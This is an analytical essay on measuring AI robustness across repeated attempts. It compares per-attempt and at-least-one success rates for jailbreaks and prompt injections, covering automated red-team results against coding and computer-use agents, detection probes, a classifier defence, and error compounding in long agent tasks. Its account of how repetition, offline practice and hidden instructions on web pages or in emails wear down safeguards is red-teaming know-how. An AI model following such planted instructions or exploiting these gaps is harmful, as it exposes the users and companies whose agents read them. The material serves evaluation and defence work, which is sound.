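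Comparing the 89% with the 31% can't show which method is better, because that would require the result for each request over the same number of tries. If every request had the same success probability, a rate of 0.56% per response would reach 89% in 392 tries. We also can't convert the 31% into a rate for 392 tries, because the answer depends on how success varies across requests. If 31% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, more tries would leave the rate at 31%. If every request had a 31% chance, 13 tries would take it above 99%.

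Repetition alone can also account for much of an attack's apparent success. An earlier study tested 17 published attack methods, counting an attack on a request as successful if any of about 50 variants worked, and compared them with a baseline of sending each request once. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the baseline succeeded for 31% of requests and the best method for 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests unaltered, 50 times each, with the randomness of the model's replies turned up, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other methods had scored below 60% on this model. Some of the 160 requests weren't really harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, which inflates all of these figures.

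Their experiment with different randomness settings, described in the opening section, also shows how heterogeneity can arise. As randomness increased, success became less likely on many requests, but on others its probability rose from practically zero to a small positive value. Those small probabilities barely raise the per-attempt rate but greatly raise the at-least-one rate.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate over attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its answers as harmful. If the mistakes are independent, 63% of targets will seem broken after 100 attempts each. A judge accurate enough to measure an average can therefore be useless for measuring an at-least-one rate. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to another.

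*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that testers report results at attempt budgets fixed in advance. This would stop testers from choosing the number of attempts that makes their own system look best. Publishing the number of successes for each target would help even more, since others could then calculate the rate for any smaller budget.

### Estimating the rate for many attempts

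Testers don't know *p* for each target, only that *c* of *n* attempts succeeded. Putting *c*/*n* into the formula in place of *p* gives a result that is too low on average, because the estimates scatter around the true *p*, and scatter lowers the result just as real differences between targets do.

An exact method avoids this bias. Imagine drawing *k* of the *n* recorded attempts at random. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, then the chance that the draw contains at least one success is

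1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Suppose that 2 of 10 attempts succeeded and we want the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using the observed 20% success rate directly gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Testers calculate the estimate for each target and average the results. OpenAI researchers introduced this estimator in 2021 for tests of code-writing models, and it is now standard. It can't estimate the chance of success for more attempts than were recorded.

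Extrapolating to more attempts requires an assumption about the targets that haven't broken yet. A target with no successes in 100 attempts might be immune, or it might have a success probability of 0.5% per attempt. At 0.5%, it had a 61% chance of surviving the 100 attempts but would almost certainly break within 1,000. Using *c*/*n* treats every target with no successes as immune.

Feng and colleagues assume instead that the success probabilities follow a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. They choose the parameters that best explain the number of successes on each target. For large numbers of attempts, the share of unbroken targets then falls in proportion to *N*^(−*α*), so that

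share unbroken after *N* attempts ≈ share unbroken after *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

If 40% of targets are unbroken after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, the forecast share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is 40% × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%. A small *α* means many targets have a close to zero chance of breaking on any one attempt, so the remaining targets break slowly.

The method was tested on 159 harmful requests, with twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case the true share was 75.2%, the new method predicted 74.3% and the obvious one 63.4%. The new method's largest error was about six points (82.5% predicted, 88.6% observed). It also predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take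 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

This is good accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation. However, a beta distribution has no group of targets with a probability of exactly zero, so a developer can't use the method to show that a model is immune to some requests. It would forecast that System B's failures keep rising towards 100%, when they stop at 10%. The tests also give little reason to trust the method for models that are immune to some attacks, since most of the twelve combinations ended with more than 85% of requests broken.

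### Attempts that aren't really different

All of these formulas assume that the attempts are separate tries. Zhang and colleagues found that some of theirs weren't. For one attack method, they had used the same text in every attempt at a given request and set the model to give its most likely reply instead of sampling at random, so the hundred attempts were in effect one attempt copied a hundred times. Inspecting the data didn't reveal the problem because each stored reply was a real reply from the model.

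Copies of a single attempt make an at-least-one rate meaningless. If that attempt fails, all hundred fail, and the target is counted as unbroken after a hundred tries when the attacker has tried only once. This can make a model look extremely robust. Zhang and colleagues switched the model to random sampling and reran all the tests. They now recommend checking for copies by dividing the number of distinct replies to each target by the number of attempts. The result should be close to 1, and theirs was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main tests after the repair. A low value should prompt a closer look but doesn't prove an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt may send the same refusal each time.

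With agents, the opposite danger is that one attempt changes the conditions for the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the exact formulas hold only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. For example, an agent that issued a refund on its first try faces a different task on its second unless the tester resets the database. A human attacker who learns from each failure also breaks the assumption, and will usually do better than the formulas predict.

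### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Outside attack testing, researchers use *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts solves a task. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. For a task with success probability *p*, this is *p*^*k*. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task on each attempt is almost certain to solve it at least once in eight attempts, but has only a 17% chance of solving it on all eight.

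When an agent's success rate varies across tasks, its pass@k (the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds) is lower, and its pass^k (the chance that all k succeed) is higher, than if it had the same average rate on every task. For example, an agent that always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 80% on both measures for any k. The gap between the two rates is therefore a rough sign of how much an agent's success on a given task depends on luck.

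If "success" means that the model behaved safely, then the reliability measure pass^k is the chance that it stayed safe on all k attempts. One minus pass^k is the chance of at least one failure, which is what an at-least-one attack rate measures.

The exact estimator for pass^k, given *c* successes in *n* trials, is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). It is correct only on average over many tasks or repetitions, and its value for a single task can be far off. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the example of an agent with 8 successes in 10 trials, for which the formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17%. With ten trials, the estimator gives 100% for ten successes, 20% for nine, 2.2% for eight and zero for anything less. Over many repetitions of the ten trials, this agent's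 estimates would average about 17%.

The right measure depends on who gets to throw away the failures:

- **Misuse:** Someone trying to get a harmful answer can ignore every refusal, so at-least-one is the right rule, with *k* set to the number of attempts a realistic attacker could make. It overstates the danger if the attacker can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.
- **Capability:** At-least-one also suits tasks where a program can check the answers, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. Without such a check, a correct answer among a hundred wrong ones is of little use, and the average success rate is a better guide.
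- **Reliability:** A customer whose refund goes to the wrong account isn't helped by the runs in which it would have gone to the right one. If an agent has to work every time, pass^k is the right measure.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, gave the model GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of 48 tasks in one group. The model solved 54% of them at least once but only 31% all three times, so for 11 of the 48 tasks, a single run could have recorded either a success or a failure. On another group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's two rates were equal, which means its three attempts at each task either all succeeded or all failed.

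Many tests would miss this difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many related studies report only the average success rate, too often from a single run, and rarely give the number of runs. By contrast, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs each of its 507 business tasks 20 times, which is enough to estimate either measure for any *k* up to 20.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. It urges NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model always fails on the same tasks. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but an overall reliability score improved only slightly, which suggests that more capable models aren't automatically more reliable.

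### When training helps on one attempt and hurts on 256

The best-known argument about crossing curves concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a method developers use to train models to reason. A model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the kinds of responses that led to correct answers more likely. The *base model* is the model before this training. Training clearly raises the success rate on a single attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve anything new.

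*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@k for base models and their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in two smaller models.

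*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later showed a typical crossing in a 7-billion-parameter model tested on 500 mathematics problems before and after a common form of the training.

| Attempts per problem | Solved by base model | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
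| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

The cause is a change in heterogeneity, similar to the difference between System A and System B. Yue and colleagues found that training increased both the number of problems a model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved. They concluded that the trained model's abilities remain bounded by the base model's, and that training mainly makes it faster at finding answers the base model could already reach.

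One objection is that the base model may be guessing. Dragoi and colleagues point to a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model reached 100% given 8,192 attempts. A hundred random guesses among 30 answers would include the correct one about 97% of the time. When Dragoi and colleagues counted only the problems that a model solved on at least 80% of attempts, the base model solved 1% across five kinds of mathematics problems, and the trained versions solved between 12% and 23%.

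Yue and colleagues had anticipated this. They read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right on an easy benchmark, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a mathematics answer as correct only if the reasoning was also correct, and found the trained model ahead at every *k* up to 1,024. They used another AI model to judge the reasoning, which let them check far more solutions than they could have read by hand, but the judge can make mistakes. Guessing probably explains some of the crossings in mathematics, though it can't easily explain those in programming.

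Chen and colleagues accept the curves but not the conclusion. They tracked individual problems during training and found that some the base model had failed on all 256 attempts became solvable. A larger number became unsolvable in 256 attempts, so the total solved fell. Some of the newly solved problems may have been very hard for the base model rather than impossible. Still, when they trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder benchmarks. This suggests that the decline comes from how developers usually apply reinforcement learning and isn't inherent to it.

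*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the clearest counterexample. On a family of puzzles, a model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, but after training in stages it could solve all of them. A jump that large is hard to explain as better access to answers the model was already producing. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the result depends on the task and model size. On problems from a mathematics competition, the curves crossed for a 7-billion-parameter model but never for a 32-billion-parameter one.

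*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may unlock new abilities on tasks at the edge of its competence. The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' observation that base models often overtake their trained versions, at least among the fairly small open models in these studies, but not the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can't teach a model anything new. Even if the share of problems solved falls from 96% to 93% after training, the 93% can include problems that the base model could hardly ever solve.

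## Attempts and scenarios in published attack tests

Few developers publish enough data to compare attempt-level and scenario-level rates. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both rates for the same attempts. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had trained on the same scenarios, made 200 attempts per scenario against each model. This gave 8,000 attempts across 40 coding scenarios and 2,800 across 14 computer-use scenarios, in which an agent operates a graphical screen. Each test ran with and without probes for hidden instructions.

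The attempt-level rate is the share of scenarios we would expect an attacker to breach with one attempt at each, picked at random from the 200 attempts made per scenario. The scenario-level rate is the share breached after all 200 attempts. The two published rates are therefore the endpoints of a single curve that plots the share of scenarios breached against the number of attempts at each.

### Fewer successful attempts, but no scenario protected

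The coding results below are for a second, stronger attacker, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. All four models had "thinking" switched on, meaning they reasoned before acting.

| Coding agent | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
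| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Probes cut the number of successful attempts against Opus 5 by 80%, from about 7,270 to 1,460, but with 200 tries at each of the 40 scenarios, the attacker breached all 40 with or without probes. How much the probes help depends on the number of tries. With one try at each scenario, an attacker would breach about 36 without probes and 7 with them.

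The scenario count doesn't show this improvement because it can't go above 40. If every scenario had only a 3% chance of a breach per attempt, 200 attempts at each would still breach all 40 about nine times in ten. A result of 40 out of 40 is therefore compatible with a success rate of 91%, 18% or 3%. A safeguard lowers the count only if it cuts the chance of success in some scenarios to around 1 in 200 or less. The probes did this against the weaker attacker, cutting its success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 0.39% of attempts and the number of scenarios it breached from 27 to 11.

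The two rates also give little information about results for the numbers of attempts in between. With probes on, ten attempts at each scenario could breach anywhere from about 23% to 87% of Opus 5's scenarios. The share would be lowest if seven scenarios account for nearly all the successes, and highest if the successes are spread evenly. The number of successes in each scenario would determine the actual share, but Anthropic doesn't publish it.

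### Differences that exceed noise and differences that don't

With probes on, Fable 5.1 looks safer than Sonnet 5 by attempts (12.80% successful against 15.76%) but less safe by scenarios (36 breached against 35). The one-scenario difference is noise and could easily disappear if Gray Swan repeated the test. A scenario counts as breached after a single success in 200 attempts, so one with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would count as breached in 63% of test runs.

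The difference by attempts is better supported. It is about 240 successes, more than five times the standard error if all attempts were independent, so Fable 5.1 probably lets fewer attacks through in these 40 scenarios. But attempts at the same scenario tend to have similar results, so the ranking might not hold for other scenarios. If the success rates of individual scenarios had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 40 of them would have a standard error of about 3 points, as large as the difference.

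Probes removed 77% of the successful attempts against Fable 5.1 but only 19% of those against Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's attempt-level success rate was about a third of Fable 5.1's without probes, but adding them made it the higher of the two. The scenario counts hardly show this large effect. These results compare products rather than models alone, because an older model answered most of Fable 5.1's requests in this test.

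Far fewer attacks worked in the computer-use tests.

| Computer-use agent | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% | 4 of 14 | 3.29% | 5 of 14 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% | 5 of 14 |

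Two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Five succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking, all in the same scenario. Counting attempts therefore favors Fable 5.1, while counting scenarios favors Opus 5. Anthropic says the difference in attempts is indistinguishable from noise, and a simple calculation supports this. If the two models were equally robust and the seven successes fell on them at random, a split at least as uneven as five to two would happen about 45% of the time.

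However, the five successful attacks on Opus 5 are very unlikely to have all fallen in the same scenario by chance. If they were scattered at random over 14 scenarios, that would happen only about once in 38,000 times. Opus 5 seems to have one weak spot, where about 2.5% of attempts succeed. The two successful attacks on Fable 5.1 might come from two weak spots or from a tiny risk in every scenario, which would be much worse against an attacker with thousands of tries.

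In the third row, probes reduced the number of successful attempts against Opus 5 with thinking turned off from 100 to 92, but raised the number of breached scenarios from four to five. Whether the safeguard seems to help or harm therefore depends on the unit, though chance could easily produce either change.

### The July configuration error

Anthropic published different figures for Opus 5 in its July 2026 card. Gray Swan later found that its runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. The tables above use the corrected results from September.

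Before the correction, Opus 5 seemed about equally robust in computer use with and without thinking. In the July tests, attacks succeeded in 0.54% of attempts with thinking and 0.39% without it, and breached one scenario in each case. In the September tests, with thinking actually off, attacks succeeded in 3.57% of attempts, twenty times the new rate with thinking, and breached four scenarios. Unlike the July tests, the September tests also let older models answer some requests. That probably doesn't explain the increase, because it also applied to the run with thinking, where the rate fell.

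The labelling error also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between similar runs. In the July coding test, the attacker breached 13 of Opus 5's 40 scenarios in the run labelled "with thinking" and 8 in the mislabelled one. Some of this gap may come from a difference in settings, since the mislabelled run used "adaptive" thinking. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to read much into a difference of a few scenarios.

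According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, that model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports an improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October. But the effect of probes on Opus 5 shows that a system can improve a lot when measured by attempts without improving at all when measured by scenarios.

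### The Gray Swan benchmark at 1, 15 and 100 attempts

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. It built a benchmark from the results with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan chose these attacks because they worked on many models. The benchmark reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

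We can compare the published rates with those we would expect if every attempt independently had the same chance of success. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model and benchmark version | One attempt | Number of attempts | Published rate | Rate if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
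| Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Fable 5, September 2026 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The published rates are lower because scenarios differ in difficulty. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's two figures would fit a benchmark in which about 22% of scenarios had a 14% chance of a breach per attempt and the others had no chance of one, though many other mixtures would also fit.

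Test results also show directly that scenarios differ. In September, an attacker with 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 had a 4.1% chance of success in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. These differences matter more as attempts add up, which is why the gap for Opus 4.5 is much wider at 100 attempts than at 10. A February computer-use test of Opus 4.6 showed a similar effect. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts worked, but the success rate had reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If all the scenarios had been equally easy to attack, it would have been practically 100%.

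When rates are this low, rounding alone can create a gap between the expected and published rates. Opus 5's 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would put the expected rate after 15 attempts between 2.2% and 3.7%. The published 2.0% is barely outside that range. For Fable 5.1, the September card gives 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15, although the expected rate after 15 attempts at 0.1% would be 1.5%. Rounding explains this gap, because the card also reports that five of 7,124 runs ended in a successful attack, or 0.07%, which would make the expected rate almost exactly 1.0%.

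Allowing 15 attempts instead of 1 narrows Opus 5's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol from about fifteenfold to tenfold, but doesn't change the order. The comparison is imperfect because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra safeguards against prompt injection, and other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. Models that were targets in a competition also tend to do worse, because people wrote the attacks to target them. Anthropic now leaves these models out of its comparison.

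The choice of scenarios can matter as much as the choice of model. The September version of the benchmark has nine more scenarios and several hundred more attacks. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, close to the older Opus 4.8's July rate of 5.5%. The September tests also included answers from fallback models, so the new scenarios may not account for the whole rise.

### A defence that helps against one try and may hurt against 34

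In the tests so far, more attempts made a safeguard look less useful but never clearly harmful. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, found a possible case of harm. They attacked Laya, a small model that reads a text and picks one of several named options, such as "positive" or "neutral" for a customer's message, without writing anything itself. For each text Laya had originally classified correctly, they tried 34 ways of pushing it towards an option the attacker chose.

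One defence renamed the options to A, B, C and so on before the model saw them, so that an option's original name planted in the text would not match any of them. Khan and P also tried cleaning the input with a filter and retraining the model on examples of attacks.

| Attacks tried on each text | No defence | Options renamed | Filter | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 20.8% | 13.3% | 5.3% |
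| 5 | 53.9% | 50.4% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 65.3% | 64.9% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| 34 | 87.0% | 92.9% | 54.0% | 57.9% |

Renaming the options lowered the average success rate of a single attack by about two percentage points, but raised the success rate of an attacker who could use the best of all 34 attacks by about six. This is probably because renaming blocked some kinds of attack and made others easier. Success fell from 36.8% to 26.0% for attacks that added new sentences to the text, and rose from 6.1% to 15.5% for attacks that changed the options or their descriptions. These effects partly offset each other in an average over all attacks, but an attacker who can choose among the attacks will use whichever one works.

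The rise at 34 attacks amounts to about 29 of 493 texts, which is probably more than chance, although Khan and P give no intervals for these figures. Some of the rise may come from the defence itself. They scored each defence on the texts that the undefended model had classified correctly, so any new mistakes that the defence caused counted against it. Renaming the options lowered accuracy on unattacked texts from 87.1% to 85.0%. The attacker in this test is also idealized, because it always knows which of the 34 attacks will work on a given text.

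The ranking of the retrained model and the filter also reverses, with retraining far better against a single attack and the filter slightly better against all 34. That second difference is small, and the people who wrote the filter knew which kinds of attack the test would include. The more reliable result is that retraining reduced the average attack's success rate to 5%, but at least one of the 34 attacks still worked on 58% of texts.

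### How many attempts an attacker really gets

Whether the 200-attempt results matter depends on how many attempts a real attacker would make. Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive because the attacker trains on the test scenarios themselves and gets many tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and each further attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. If this is right, *k* (the number of attempts) should be small, perhaps between 1 and 15, and the attempt-level rate is the better guide.

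The count of 40 breached scenarios would then understate how useful probes are, provided that somebody acts on their warnings. Against Opus 5, the stronger attacker succeeded on about 91% of attempts without probes and 18% with them, so the probes stopped roughly 73% of attempts. If the first warning ends the attack, the attacker's chance of succeeding before it is about 18/(18 + 73), or 20%, in each scenario. If the probes silently block each attempt and let the attacker continue, the attacker gets all 200 tries and breaches every scenario.

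Anthropic's cards contain a reply to this objection. One hidden instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, and an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. No single victim sees repeated attempts, so there may be nothing suspicious to notice. In these cases, *k* should be the number of agents that read the instruction, which could be far more than 200.

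For such attacks, the attempt-level rate multiplied by the number of agents is a good measure of total harm, because it gives the expected number of victims whether or not the agents' responses are independent. If 1,000 agents read an instruction that works 0.2% of the time, we would expect two victims. The scenario-level rate, which is the chance of at least one victim, is 86% if the responses are independent, but only 0.2% if the instruction works on either all of the agents or none. This rate matters when a single breach is enough to cause the harm, for instance if one employee's agent can expose a whole company's files. In that case, *k* should be the number of that company's agents likely to read the instruction.

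Attackers can also practise out of their target's sight by trying many attacks on their own account and sending only one that worked. They may not know the target's exact set-up, but attacks often carry over from one system to another. Some of Anthropic's browser attacks on Opus 4.7 still worked on later models when the safeguards were off. Khan and P found a correlation of 0.95 between the success rates of the same attacks on two versions of Laya. A test with 200 attempts may therefore reasonably imitate the practice stage, even if the victim receives only one message. To limit *k* for this kind of attacker, a developer would have to detect the practice, because the attacker has already used the other 199 tries before the message arrives.

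## Steps and episodes: when small error rates add up and when they do not

When an agent works through a long task, one bad step can often ruin the whole episode. If every error is fatal and the steps are independent, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. People often use this calculation to argue that agents can't be trusted with long tasks. Whether the argument holds depends on what happens after an error and on how errors are spread across episodes.

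### From independent steps to hazards

Suppose an episode has *N* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of the others, and a single error spoils the result. Then

chance of success = *p*^*N*.

When the per-step success rate *p* is 99%, the agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, lets it handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

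A more general version uses the hazard, which here is the probability *h*ᵢ that step *i* ruins the episode, given that no earlier step has:

chance of success = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*_N).

This is true of any agent, because it follows from applying the definition of conditional probability at each step. The independent-steps model is the special case in which the hazard is 1 − *p* at every step of every episode. Real agents can differ from this model in several ways.

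Agents can recover from some of their errors. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of its errors leaves an error unrepaired on 0.2% of steps, so it completes 82% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if it repaired none.

Errors can also have a shared cause, such as a missing tool or a misleading instruction that affects a whole episode. Suppose the hazard is 2% per step in half of the episodes and zero in the rest. The average hazard at the first step is 1%, but the agent completes 57% of 100-step tasks. Although the hazard is constant within each episode, the average among episodes still running falls to about 0.24% by the hundredth step, because most of the episodes with a 2% hazard have already failed.

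For a given average error rate, uneven difficulty between episodes raises the success rate, but uneven difficulty between the steps of one episode lowers it. If 19 steps never fail and the twentieth fails half the time, the average step succeeds 97.5% of the time. The simple formula predicts that the episode has a 60% chance of success (0.975²⁰), but the real chance is 50%.

### Twenty linked subtasks

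*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' actual results with the independent-steps prediction. Each task starts with a failed request to a simulated online service, and the agent has to repair the request and return the right data. The paper tests 19 models on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20 subtasks in the same simulated worlds.

GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If the subtasks in a chain were independent, it would have passed about 35% of the 20-subtask chains (0.949²⁰), but it passed 72.7%. That figure comes from 55 runs in 11 worlds, and its 90% interval is 45.5% to 90.9%, which excludes 35%. For all 19 models together, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. The pooled figures leave out two worlds whose 20-subtask chains no model passed. Including them lowers the actual rate to 60.9%.

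However, the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that matter for it, so a chain isn't 20 tests in a row. Successful runs made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. If only six of the 20 subtasks had to succeed, independence would predict a 73% success rate for GPT-5.5 (0.949⁶), almost exactly the observed rate. The gap between 0.949²⁰ and the observed rate shows that the forecast was bad, but it doesn't show that the errors depended on one another.

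The distribution of failures is better evidence of a shared cause. In the nine worlds behind the 74.4% pass rate, the models failed 219 of 855 runs. About 169 of those failures came from two worlds, where they passed 4% and 18% of runs. In the other seven they passed about 92%, roughly the same as on single subtasks. Nearly all the failures in the two worst worlds were of one kind, in which the agent did the work correctly and then returned a wrong or incomplete answer. The 74.4% average therefore describes neither the seven worlds where a long chain was hardly more difficult than a single subtask nor the two where one obstacle stopped nearly every run.

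### Whether clustered errors make long runs worse

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) seems to conflict with this. It argues that success falls faster than *p*^*N* predicts because a confused agent tends to stay confused, which makes errors positively correlated. The paper tested ten open models on 396 tasks, sorted into four groups by the time a person would need. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks (up to five minutes) to 52.1% on very long ones (two hours or more).

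Errors that cluster in fewer runs can't make error-free runs rarer if the average error rate stays the same. In 100-step runs where 1% of steps are wrong, 37% of runs contain no errors if the errors are independent. If a shared cause confines all the errors to a tenth of the runs, at least 90% contain none. An agent that makes more errors after its first has a higher average error rate, but its chance of an error-free run is still *p*^*N*, where *p* is its chance of getting each step right before any error has occurred and *N* is the number of steps.

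The data don't show a consistent pattern either. Khanal and colleagues treat a long task (30 minutes to two hours) as four times a short one, and their example, Qwen3 30B, did worse than that rule predicts. The table applies the same rule to five of the ten models.

| Model | Short tasks | Predicted for long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 84.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 78.8% |
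| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 30% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12.1% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted on long tasks, though only Mistral 24B's gap is clearly larger than noise. Six of the ten did worse than predicted on medium tasks (5 to 30 minutes), if those count as twice as long as short ones. The prediction for long tasks treats them as four times as long as short ones, but the study's own definitions make them at least six times as long. With a factor of six, all ten models do better than predicted.

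None of this is a clean test, because the time a person needs to finish a task is a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent. Across the four groups, a score that gives credit for finished subtasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

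The share of GLM-4.5 Air's episodes that ended before it had finished the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues also see this as evidence of correlated errors, but an agent that fails on the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors. A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start, which would raise the chance of failure at each step but not necessarily make one error more likely to lead to another.

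### After the first mistake

For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and had people mark the first mistake in each. In the software engineering and computer use runs, they also had a right-or-wrong label for every step, which makes it possible to measure how errors cluster.

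| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong steps after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Overall share of wrong steps this implies | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Runs without errors, given this clustering | 43% | 17% |
| Runs without errors, if errors were independent | 25% | 2% |

The last three rows follow from the first two if the chance of an error at each step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, and if runs have the average length for their field (28 and 33 steps). If *a* is the error rate after a correct step and *b* the rate after a wrong one, the overall share of wrong steps settles at *a*/(*a* + 1 − *b*). As the argument about correlation predicts, clustering makes runs without errors much more common than they would be if errors were independent and occurred at the same overall rate.

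The jump in the error rate after a wrong step could occur even if one mistake doesn't cause the next, because a step that follows a mistake is more likely to come from a run with a hard task or a weak model, where any step is more likely to be wrong. To separate these explanations, the study used AI judges to label each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, which suggests that some mistakes cause later ones, though two judges agreed only moderately on these labels.

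An error matters less if the agent can still finish the task. Overall, agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made at least one mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. The overall rate is closer to the computer-use rate because about three quarters of the runs were computer use.

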